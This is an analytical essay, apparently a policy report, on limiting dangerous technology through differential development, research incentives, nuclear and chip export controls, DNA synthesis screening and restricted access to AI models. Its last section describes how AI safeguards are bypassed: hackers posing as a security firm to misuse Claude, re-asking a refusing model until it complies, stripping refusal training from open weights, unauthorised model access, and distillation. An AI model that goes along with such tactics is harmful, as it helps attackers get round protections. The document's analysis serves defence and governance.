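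None of the ways of redirecting research could work under these conditions. There was no foreign funding to withdraw, journals received no papers to reject, and a Soviet scientist who refused to take part risked far more than the disapproval of colleagues. Rewards encouraged the weapons research, because the military gave molecular biologists money and equipment that they had lacked for decades. Illegal CFC-11 production was detectable in the air over Hawaii, but a weapons laboratory that causes no accident leaves very little trace and looks like a vaccine plant from outside. Proposals to restrict AI research by treaty face the same difficulty, since much of that work also takes place in ordinary-looking buildings.

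### Getting the protection first

If hidden work can go on for seventeen years in a country that has promised to stop it, it makes sense to prepare for some hidden work to succeed. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies" (quoted in Nielsen, 2024, *Notes on Differential Technological Development*). Bostrom thought that a ban could rarely stop all work on a technology, but that people could still influence the order in which technologies arrive.

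In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned this into advice for governments and other funders to assess a whole portfolio of research instead of judging each project alone. Co-author Sandberg distinguishes three kinds of protective technology in his own chapter. Safety technologies alter the dangerous thing itself, as electronic locks on nuclear weapons do. Defensive technologies leave it unchanged but reduce the damage, as seat belts do. Substitutes replace it, as new refrigerants replaced CFCs. New encryption methods are a current example of defence. A large quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption in use today, so people are trying to replace that encryption before anyone builds one.

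Sandberg also gives a reason why starting protective research is easier than stopping dangerous research. Suppose that twenty laboratories independently consider a harmful experiment, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 64 per cent, because stopping the experiment requires all twenty to judge correctly. A protective project needs only one funder who sees its value, even if nineteen others turn it down.

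Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his version d/acc. *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025) describes its aim as decentralised, democratic and differential defensive acceleration. Buterin prefers defences that people can adopt for themselves, without giving a central authority power over everybody else. One example is cleaner indoor air, because a good filter removes both natural and engineered viruses without its owner needing to know who released them.

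### Which work protects?

Defensive technologies are often hard to identify. Nielsen gives the example of Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield, which sounds purely protective but might make a country more willing to strike first because it could block retaliation. He lists others on which well-informed people disagree, including implants that link a brain to a computer and schemes to cool the Earth's climate. Even vaccines can help an attacker who vaccinates his own side. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom recommended developing superintelligent AI early because it would help with other dangers, but Nielsen suspects that few people today would call that protective work.

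People have also failed to foresee that research would have military uses. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no value in it. American engineers translated it and used it to design a stealth bomber.

Sandberg replies that anyone could foresee some dangers, such as that a nuclear bomb would be more destructive than a conventional one, or that making a virus more transmissible carries a risk. He expects foresight to work best where the danger follows from a technology's defining feature or where the technology improves in small steps, and worst for general-purpose technologies. So a funder can back air filters and better tests for disease with some confidence, but should be much less sure about a broad programme in AI or synthetic biology that is merely labelled defensive.

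Economists have also questioned the value of slowing science down. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) assumes that large, mostly responsible organisations get each new capability some years before small groups do. If science advances at a rate *g* each year and small groups lag by *T* years, the large organisations' capabilities are (1 + *g*) to the power *T* times those of the small groups. With a lag of twenty years, that factor is about 1.5 when science grows at 2 per cent a year and about 2.2 at 4 per cent. Faster science therefore helps the large organisations defend against small groups, even if AI gives those groups early access to some of the new capabilities.

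The result depends on the lag staying the same length when science speeds up, and on safety depending on ratios. If one new weapon has no defence at all, a better ratio elsewhere won't help. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defence for a similar reason, because defences would have to be good enough against every kind of weapon of mass destruction. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) supports slowing down, using a model of a society that expands a risky technology gradually. Going slowly lets people learn whether the technology is harmful, and gives them time to build institutions and safeguards while its scale is still small enough for those to work.

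### Why researchers stay in a dirty field

Slowing down and defending both push against whatever attracted researchers in the first place. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, modelled that attraction for energy, where the choice is between improving clean machines and improving dirty ones. Researchers in the model go wherever they expect more profit. The ratio of expected profits is

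Πc / Πd = (ηc / ηd) × (pc / pd)^(1/(1 − α)) × (Lc / Ld) × (Ac / Ad)

Here c stands for clean and d for dirty. Π is the expected profit from research in a sector, and η is the chance that a research project there succeeds. The sector's output sells at price p, and L is the labour it employs, which indicates the size of the market for new machines. A is the average quality of the sector's machines in the previous period, and α is the share of income that goes to machines, which Acemoglu and colleagues set at one third. If the ratio is above 1, clean research has the higher expected profit.

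Prices draw researchers to the backward sector, because its product is scarce and therefore expensive. The size of the market and the quality already achieved usually draw them to the advanced one. Which pull is stronger depends on how easily buyers can replace one product with the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε. If ε is 3, a 1 per cent rise in the relative price of dirty energy increases the use of clean energy, relative to dirty, by about 3 per cent. Once Acemoglu and colleagues work out prices and employment from the quality of the machines, the ratio simplifies, apart from a correction close to 1, to

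Πc / Πd ≈ (ηc / ηd) × (Ac / Ad)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

If research is equally likely to succeed in both sectors, ε is 3, and clean machines are half as good as dirty ones (a gap invented for illustration), then the exponent is 4/3, and one half to the power 4/3 is about 0.4. A researcher working on clean machines can expect to earn only about 40 per cent of what one working on dirty machines earns, so everybody works on dirty machines, which improve further and make clean research even less attractive.

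A subsidy that multiplies the profit from clean research by a little over 2.6 moves researchers from dirty technology to clean. Clean machines then improve while dirty ones stand still. If clean machines improve by 2 per cent a year, the growth rate Acemoglu and colleagues use in their calculations, they catch up after about 35 years. Once they are 20 per cent better than dirty machines, clean research is roughly a quarter more profitable than dirty research without any subsidy. The government can then stop paying, because researchers will stay with the more advanced technology, as they did when it was the dirty one.

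A temporary subsidy solves the problem permanently only if the two products are close substitutes, which requires ε to be at least 1.5 when α is one third. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, the subsidy still moves the researchers, but use of the dirty product keeps rising as the economy grows, so the government has to keep intervening. If ε is below 1, the products are complements, and a temporary subsidy doesn't change where researchers work in the long run.

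Waiting makes the change more expensive because the dirty machines keep improving in the meantime. In one of the paper's calculations, which assumes very close substitutes and a low discount rate, a ten-year delay does as much harm as cutting consumption by 8.5 per cent in every period. Relying on a carbon tax alone is also costly. In another calculation, the tax has to start 40 times higher than if it were combined with a research subsidy. In a National Bureau of Economic Research version of the paper, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues add that richer countries may be able to prevent a global disaster by acting alone if the substitutes are close enough.

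Patent data suggest that both forces in the model are real. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) compares patents from car-industry firms across 80 countries. The firms faced different fuel prices, including tax, because they sold in different markets. Those facing higher prices patented more electric, hybrid and hydrogen technology and less combustion-engine technology. Firms with a history of combustion-engine patents also tended to file more of them, as the model predicts. The study is observational and covers one industry, but Acemoglu and colleagues cite earlier work by David Popp that found a similar effect of energy prices on energy-saving patents between 1970 and 1994.

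### From engines to pathogens

The model fits mirror life better than it fits most dangerous research. Mirror life has no established field to overtake, and mirror-image molecules offer much of what the organisms promised. Modest funding for safer work could keep scientists away from mirror organisms before any of them has built a career there. The same reasoning applies to embryo editing when parents want to avoid a disease, because most of them could get nearly the same result by testing their embryos. But testing can't give parents a taller or cleverer child than any of their embryos would become.

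The two sides of the gain-of-function debate in effect disagree about ε, or how well safer research can replace the risky work. More than for profits, academic virologists compete for grants and publications, which a funder can also offer for safer projects. Bhattacharya's supporters think little would be lost by switching. His critics believe that only gain-of-function work can answer some questions about pandemics, so a temporary subsidy would redirect scientists only while it lasted.

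The model also relies on an assumption that fails in biology. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that improving a coal plant does not help anyone design a solar panel, although they say their results hold if the two technologies share some knowledge. Research into how a virus escapes a vaccine can help both people who want to improve the vaccine and people who want to defeat it. Funding protective research may therefore also advance dangerous research.

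The biggest difference is that pollution in the model depends on the total amount of dirty production, so a policy that moves nearly every researcher succeeds, whereas a single laboratory could start a pandemic. Some researchers also want the dangerous result itself. A state that wants a weapon won't work on a vaccine instead, however generous the grant, and the Soviet programme had no shortage of money for medicines. Rewards can draw almost everyone out of a dangerous field except the people who most want to be in it. Those people still need equipment, materials and, often, a company willing to make DNA for them.

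## Can harmful actors be kept from dangerous materials and equipment?

People who want to do harm usually have to get materials or equipment from someone else, and a government that controls the supply can refuse them. This works best when few companies sell the item, because officials then have few sellers to watch. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The item must also be hard to copy, or buyers who are refused will make it themselves. Sellers must be able to find out who their customers are, and they must all follow the same rule, because otherwise a strict seller will lose the order to a lax one.

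Choke points in the supply of dangerous materials and equipment tend to become less effective over time. High prices attract new suppliers, and a country that can't buy something has a good reason to learn to make it. Front companies place orders for people whom no seller would knowingly supply. Governments that once agreed on a rule fall out over other issues and stop enforcing it.

Competition among sellers does a lot to weaken these controls. Gheorghe (2019) calculates in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that a buyer who has ten possible suppliers and plays four off against each other at a time can choose from 210 groups of four. By the same formula, a buyer with five suppliers can choose from only five. When many suppliers want an order, they compete by asking fewer questions as well as by lowering their prices.

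### Nuclear weapons: safeguards, supplier rules and licences

A nuclear bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment plants produce the uranium, and reprocessing plants extract the plutonium from used reactor fuel. Gheorghe's worldwide data cover 254 such plants and 1,445 reactors, so there are fewer of these sensitive plants to watch than reactors.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They also accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A government declares its material and plants, and inspectors verify the declaration. As Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* explains, this does little to detect undeclared plants. In the 1990s the IAEA discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme and that Romania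 and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. It then drew up a stricter agreement that gives inspectors more access, but only in the 140 countries that have accepted it.

Exporting countries added their own rules after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. They agreed on a "trigger list" of goods they would sell only under safeguards, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's guidelines are voluntary, but each member writes them into its own law. To export a listed item, a company must apply to its government for a licence, stating what it is selling, to whom and for what purpose. According to Gheorghe, the trade in enrichment and reprocessing plants shrank to almost nothing, while reactor sales continued under safeguards.

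Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than experts once expected. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that launched one (16 according to another summary of the paper) and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. South Africa later dismantled its six warheads, which leaves nine nuclear-armed states.

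The worst known breach of these controls began inside a supplier. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch engineering firm, where he had access to European designs for gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. He took the designs home, and Pakistan based its enrichment programme on them. He later sold centrifuges, parts and drawings abroad through middlemen and workshops in several countries. Iran started a secret enrichment programme in the late 1980s and imported key equipment for it from Pakistan and China, according to Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program*. In October 2003 inspectors found centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya. Early the next year Khan confessed to running a supply network. It had supplied at least three countries, according to Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*.

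Khan's network got around almost every part of the system. It added a supplier that belonged to no export-control group, and it split the work so that no single order looked like an order for a centrifuge plant. A Malaysian company that made many of the parts said it hadn't known what they were for.

### Kemp's case against relying on denial

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former State Department adviser, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that exporters could withhold. A small centrifuge plant is also very hard to detect, so a country could build one in secret.

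Kemp's evidence comes from the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and from interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. The necessary tools were at the leading edge of engineering in the 1950s, but no longer were by the end of the 1980s. Jenkins, who was British ambassador to the IAEA, cites Kemp's finding in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* quotes an early warning to the American government, a since declassified contractor's report which concluded that building a small secret plant "would not be too difficult".

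Many countries can build the bomb but few have, so most of them must not want it. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but did not go on to build weapons. Kemp argues that a country with no pressing enemy would lose more in trade and alliances than it would gain from a weapon, and that most governments see giving up the bomb as part of being a respectable country. He would therefore put more effort into easing the threats that make governments want the bomb, and into making leaders who seek it look like villains instead of heroes.

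According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp doesn't want to scrap export controls, which he thinks still help against high-performance centrifuges and against routes to the bomb that don't use centrifuges. He also accepts that some governments, such as Libya's and possibly Iraq's, can't manage a research programme, and he says technology controls can make that weakness worse.

Gheorghe gives denial much more credit. Seven of the ten nuclear states got their weapons between 1945 and 1974, when suppliers competed freely. Two followed between 1975 and 1990, after the United States and the Soviet Union had begun working together to restrain suppliers, and only one has done so since. She also finds that nuclear trade contributed, to varying degrees, to eight of the ten programmes, so even countries that might have managed alone preferred to buy.

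The dates fit her theory, but they also fit other explanations. During the same years, the United States renewed its promises to defend allies that gave up nuclear weapons, and membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty grew quickly. With only ten cases, nobody can cleanly separate these causes.

The evidence that supply controls delay a programme is stronger than the evidence that they stop one. Koch (2019), in *Frustration and Delay*, argues from case studies that states which can't import what they need turn to expensive, inefficient methods that slow their work. Iran may be an example. It went years without making one of its centrifuge models, and Burkhard and Albright, in *Further Indications of Iran's Renewed Interest in Maraging Steel*, report speculation that it lacked a particular steel. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* mentions evidence that sanctions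 and other pressure slowed Iran, though it kept enriching uranium and installing centrifuges. Sabotage and diplomacy also affected the programme, so export controls don't account for all of the delay.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, points out that a credible threat of American sanctions also deters the countries that depend most on the United States from starting a programme. Only isolated governments go ahead, and sanctions rarely change their minds, so judging sanctions by those governments alone makes them look like a failure.

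Kemp seems right that export controls can't stop a competent and determined state. But they can delay it, which gives diplomats time to work on its motives, so export controls and diplomacy depend on each other. His argument is about governments, though, and a terrorist group has no trade agreement to lose or reputation to protect, so appeals to self-interest won't restrain it. It also can't run a secret enrichment plant, so guarding existing bomb material remains the best protection against it.

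### Made-to-order DNA

Biologists order DNA by sending a company a file with the genetic sequence they want, and the company makes the molecule and posts it. Most customers want it for ordinary work on medicines, crops or enzymes, but a few sequences could help someone make a toxin or a virus. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) describes DNA synthesis as a choke point in AI-assisted protein engineering, because a protein designed on a computer is only information until someone makes the DNA for it.

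A careful provider confirms that the customer exists, belongs to a real organisation and has a plausible reason for the order. It also uses software to compare the sequence with a database of dangerous ones. If the software flags the order, a trained employee reviews it and may question the customer, refuse the order or call the authorities. The provider may sell a university virologist a sequence that it would refuse to sell to an unknown buyer with a private address.

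These checks cost money and slow down orders, so a provider that skips them can charge less and deliver faster. Nuclear exporters faced the same temptation in the 1960s. A binding rule would remove this advantage, but at the start of 2026 the United States, the EU and Britain all lacked a law requiring every provider to screen.

In 2024 the US government published a framework under which researchers with federal funding should buy synthetic genetic material only from providers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Some older American laws bind companies, but they cover only narrow cases, such as genetic material that could itself produce certain listed viruses. Britain's guidance of October 2024 is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening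 compulsory, but it will not be binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

According to heise online's *Study*, Wittmann and colleagues used freely available AI to design more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins, then tested whether four screening software systems would detect them. Microsoft's page on the research reports that thousands of the variants went undetected. Some systems did much worse than others.

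The researchers then worked with the software's makers on a fix. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the systems afterwards detected on average 97 per cent of the variants that seemed most likely to work like the original protein. This figure isn't directly comparable with the first result, which covers all the variants. An average over several systems also overstates the protection they give, since a criminal needs to find only the weakest one.

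The test took place entirely on computers. GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, notes that nobody knows how these proteins would behave in the real world, so some of the missed designs may be harmless. Screening also depends on a list of known dangers. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting which newly invented proteins might be dangerous would be a significant future challenge.

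More alarmingly, MIT researchers reported in 2024 that they had placed real orders, with the FBI's knowledge, and obtained fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 36 of 38 providers. Better software alone wouldn't fix this, because providers also have to question customers and act on the answers. Warning one another about suspicious customers would help, but competing companies have little reason to share such information unless a law requires it.

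Laboratories can also buy a benchtop machine and make DNA themselves. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) cites James Diggans, a co-author of the Wittmann paper, as saying that a 2023 American executive order encouraged manufacturers to check who buys these machines. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Even a strict check at the sale happens only once, whereas a DNA provider can check every order. As the machines get better, fewer people will need a provider.

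### AI chips: what the American controls cover

A chip is much easier to control than a file. The most advanced AI chips come from a handful of designers and factories, and no country can quickly build a competing industry. Since October 2022, companies have needed an American licence to export to China any chips above set performance levels, servers containing them, or the most advanced chipmaking equipment. The rules also cover many goods that foreign companies make with American technology. In 2023, officials tightened the limits because Nvidia, the leading designer, had produced slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers.

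The United States tightened and loosened its rules on chip exports several times in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration announced limits on chip sales to most of the world, partly to prevent resale to China. The Trump administration withdrew them in May, just before companies had to comply. In April it had stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China, but that summer it allowed them again in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

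On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) notes that on the same day the Justice Department revealed a major smuggling case, which involved some H200s. In January 2026 the Commerce Department put Trump's decision into a rule under which officials consider each export application instead of refusing by default.

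EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reported on 1 December that the US government would require licences for shipments of advanced chips to five countries, with an exception for some companies with American headquarters. The government was therefore making it easier to sell some powerful chips to China directly and harder to send others there through a third country. These policies are consistent if officials want to choose which chips China gets, but they make it harder to identify the harm officials are trying to prevent.

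A licence system also needs staff who can judge technical applications and spot false ones. In *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democratic member of the House committee that oversees export controls, blames dysfunction at the responsible agency on its leaders' distrust of career staff. She is a political opponent of the administration, but her point about expertise is reasonable.

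### How chips reach China anyway

On 1 October 2026, American prosecutors announced charges against Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company. They allege that he and others used false paperwork to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. The buyers allegedly included the Chinese government. If a server with eight chips costs about $300,000, $300 million would buy around 1,000 servers containing 8,000 chips, not far below the 10,000 that Barnett gives as the low end for training a frontier model. The arrest did not prevent the alleged shipments, which took place about two years earlier, in 2023 and 2024.

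Barnett also cites a larger case, which became public in March 2026, in which prosecutors charged three men connected with the American server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* reports that the alleged scheme involved $2.5 billion in sales to a company in Southeast Asia, and that more than $510 million worth of servers went on to China. Headlines usually give the $2.5 billion figure. In October, NDTV Profit (2026) reported that a Super Micro contractor had pleaded guilty in the case.

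The conspirators allegedly got through an inspection by putting serial-number stickers from Nvidia boxes on dummy servers. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* describes a surveillance video in which someone uses a hair dryer to peel the stickers off. Inspectors can't detect the swap just by counting boxes and reading labels, but they probably can by switching on a few servers.

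Officials think Nvidia should have been suspicious much earlier. OBON, the Bangkok company that bought the servers, would have needed about 100 megawatts of data centre capacity to run them, and all of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared". Nobody has accused Nvidia of helping smugglers. It earns money on each sale wherever the chips end up, so it has little commercial reason to ask how a customer will power them.

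Nobody knows how many chips have reached China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, put the number for 2024 alone between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Engadget cites a Bloomberg report that operators in western China were building data centres with room for 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors, and that American officials now believe China has smuggled in at least that many. These officials haven't published their evidence. The prosecutions give only a lower limit, because they cover only the smugglers who were caught.

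Prosecutors had also charged four people in November 2025 with smuggling hundreds of chips, partly through a front company called Janford Realtor. Maruccia (2025), in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, wrote that the arrests and reported orders from Beijing to use domestic chips had effectively ended the smuggling. The 2026 cases make it very unlikely that smuggling as a whole had ended. As long as chips sell for far more in China than elsewhere, others will replace the smugglers who go to prison.

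### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

The black market suggests that the controls have some effect, because buyers would not pay middlemen and risk prison for goods they could buy openly. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Smuggled chips are also a poor substitute for legal ones, because Nvidia says it does not support or repair them.

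Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed close behind American ones. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. Smuggling may partly explain this, since Maruccia cites reports that smuggled chips contributed to DeepSeek's model. The size of the gap doesn't measure the effect of the controls, because nobody can observe how far Chinese companies would have got with free access to chips.

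A comparison of the best models may also miss some effects of a chip shortage. A company with few chips can concentrate them on one excellent model and still be unable to run many experiments or serve many customers. The controls most likely slowed Chinese AI somewhat, limiting the amount of AI that companies could run more than the quality of their best models.

In the longer term, the controls may instead help China to make its own advanced chips. China insists that they have already strengthened its chip industry. Nvidia, which wants looser rules, says that Chinese buyers don't need to smuggle chips because the Chinese company Huawei has made so much progress. Both have an interest in making these claims, and the continued smuggling suggests that Chinese chips aren't yet good enough or plentiful enough. But the history of the centrifuge gives some reason to think that they eventually will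 be.

### The three choke points compared

| Condition | Nuclear material and plants | Made-to-order DNA | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can see the activity | Mostly: inspectors check declared sites but may miss a small hidden plant | Partly: each provider sees its own orders, but nobody sees them all | Partly: sellers know the first buyer but often not the last |
| They have a means to act | Yes: refuse a licence, impose sanctions or, rarely, bomb a site | Yes: refuse the order | Yes: refuse a licence, seize a shipment or withhold repairs |
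| They have the authority to act | Strong over exporters, weak over a state working alone | Weak: most screening was voluntary at the start of 2026 | Strong in the United States, but dependent on other governments abroad |
| They can act before the harm is done | Often: a weapons programme usually takes years | Only until the parcel leaves | Sometimes: arrests may follow shipments by years |

Rivals helped to enforce nuclear controls, an advantage that the table leaves out. CISSM's *Strategic Trade Controls and Emerging Tech* (2023), from the University of Maryland, compares these controls with the Cold War controls on conventional military technology that the United States and its allies used against the Soviet bloc. The nuclear controls were weaker than some people wanted, but they were more stable and more successful than the Cold War controls. The chip controls resemble the Cold War policy,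 since China is their target and has a strong reason to help its companies get around them. DNA screening could in principle resemble the nuclear system, because no government wants outsiders to start an epidemic.

Chips are also much more widely used for ordinary purposes than bomb material is. A hall full of AI chips may be lawful, whereas undeclared weapons-grade uranium is a serious violation wherever an inspector finds it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) warns that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations of what AI governance can achieve.

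The three controls differ most in how much can leak before they fail. China needs hundreds of thousands of chips and has to replace them every few years, so chip controls can still be useful even if a few thousand are smuggled in. Nuclear controls have to be tighter, because a state needs enough material for only a few bombs. DNA screening has the least room for error, since a virus can copy itself and one wrongly approved order might be enough, but it has the weakest legal backing of the three.

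Chip controls would also leave gaps even if customs officers stopped every banned shipment. Chinese companies can rent computing time on Nvidia chips in other countries, and a person with no chips can use a model that somebody else has trained.

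## Can harmful actors be kept from powerful AI models, and for how long?

The developer of a hosted model can refuse access to anyone it distrusts, but it is hard to tell which users intend harm. A request to find flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's maker or from a gang that wants to break into it.

### How developers turn people away

Most people who use an AI model give its developer little more than an email address and a payment card. Developers reserve thorough identity checks for customers who want riskier capabilities, and give those who pass a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes separate verification programmes for security teams and biologists who want Mythos 5.2's advanced capabilities.

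OpenAI and Anthropic also refuse to serve customers in China and some other countries. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to any company more than half owned by firms from those countries, wherever it is based, because a Chinese company could otherwise buy access through a foreign subsidiary. Regional bans work best against businesses that publish financial accounts and sign contracts. An individual can get around them by borrowing somebody else's account or using a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location.

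Monitoring catches some of the people who get past these checks, since a long series of requests often reveals a purpose that a single request doesn't. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations. They had told the model that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and banned the accounts over about the next ten days, but by then a few of the break-ins had succeeded.

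A developer can monitor only the prompts and answers it can read. By default, Anthropic requires Mythos customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Some businesses don't want to allow this, so Anthropic is preparing a system that runs automated checks on prompts and answers stored on the customer's infrastructure.

None of this helps if somebody steals a model's weights (its trained parameters). Developers limit which employees can access the weights, encrypt them, and restrict how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. A large model's weights take a long time to copy over a slow connection, which gives security staff time to notice the theft. Nevo and colleagues (2024) listed 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five levels of security in the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The highest level is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states, and they thought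 developers would need help from governments to reach it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

A developer can also try to make a model less useful to harmful actors who get hold of it. The usual method is to train the finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can often undo that training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute's testers didn't need to undo it in DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, because when the model refused a task, they could get past the refusal by asking again a few times.

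For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models knew much less about such threats and did about as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore this knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models whose safeguards were added only after training.

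A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt or gives the model a search tool, so filtering hinders a novice who doesn't know what to look for much more than a biologist who already has the right papers. A larger model might also work out some of what its developer left out of the training data. The models tested were very small. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 320 billion parameters, more than forty times as many as they had.

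Filtering also suits biology better than hacking. A developer can remove a toxin recipe from the training data, but finding flaws in software draws on the same skill as writing it. The model card for *GLM-5.3* reports that cyber capability developed faster than Z.ai expected as it did more post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text. Z.ai had kept the same base model it used for the previous version, GLM-5.2. There was no obvious collection of hacking manuals to delete, and removing the underlying skill would leave a model that couldn't program.

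### Who got Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and estimated that the model was roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend.

According to Fortune (2026), the first recipients included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, along with about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model for defensive work and share what they learned. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, which it says are in more than fifteen countries.

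Fortune (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a small group Anthropic hadn't approved had also been using Mythos Preview continuously since its release. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's habits from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group reportedly hadn't used the model for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story appeared in late April. Anthropic said it was investigating.

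Nothing in these reports suggests that the group copied the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access once it had identified the accounts. That makes the breach far less serious than a theft of the weights. But the group had no great resources, yet almost from the first day it got around one of the strictest access policies any AI company had adopted. Each new partner adds its own staff and contractors, and with some 200 organisations, Anthropic has to rely on many people it has never met.

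Anthropic has since made the capability more widely available, through a programme that lets security teams apply for advanced cyber functions on its ordinary models too. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, a general product, scores 67.6 per cent without safeguards on a test of cyberattack scenarios, against 61.7 per cent for the restricted Mythos 5.1. Anthropic once controlled access to this skill by withholding a model, but now only safeguards prevent ordinary customers from using it in Opus 5.5.

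### Who got GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced the same choice a few months later with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "critical" for cybersecurity. A model with that rating can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

OpenAI gave full access to its Astra model to a small group of testers who protect critical infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers include the US government and some companies from OpenAI's trusted-access programme, and that OpenAI declined to name the companies. Other approved organisations, in a programme called Daybreak, got a version for what Fortune describes as common cyber-defence tasks. Paying ChatGPT customers were due to get Astra without its most advanced cyber capabilities within days of its debut on 3 September.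 OpenAI said it had trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and had added monitoring that can interrupt suspicious activity.

Defenders had complained about the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models were refusing requests from many of them, and that OpenAI responded in August with a more permissive version of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, so it has both a commercial reason and a good public-interest reason to enlarge the trusted group.

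Reporters covering Astra's launch described no breach like the one at Anthropic. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because their reports were early and outsiders can't examine the security of testers whose names they don't know.

### How people get round a refusal

Someone who is refused access by a developer might steal the model's weights or get in through an approved customer. A company with more money can copy much of a model's behaviour by collecting many of its answers and training its own model to respond in the same way, which developers call distillation. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of distilling an Anthropic model. The accusation comes from a rival government, but it would fit with Moonshot's Kimi K3 being relatively weak at hacking. A copier learns only from the answers it can get,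 so safeguards that block dangerous answers may also keep some dangerous abilities out of the copy.

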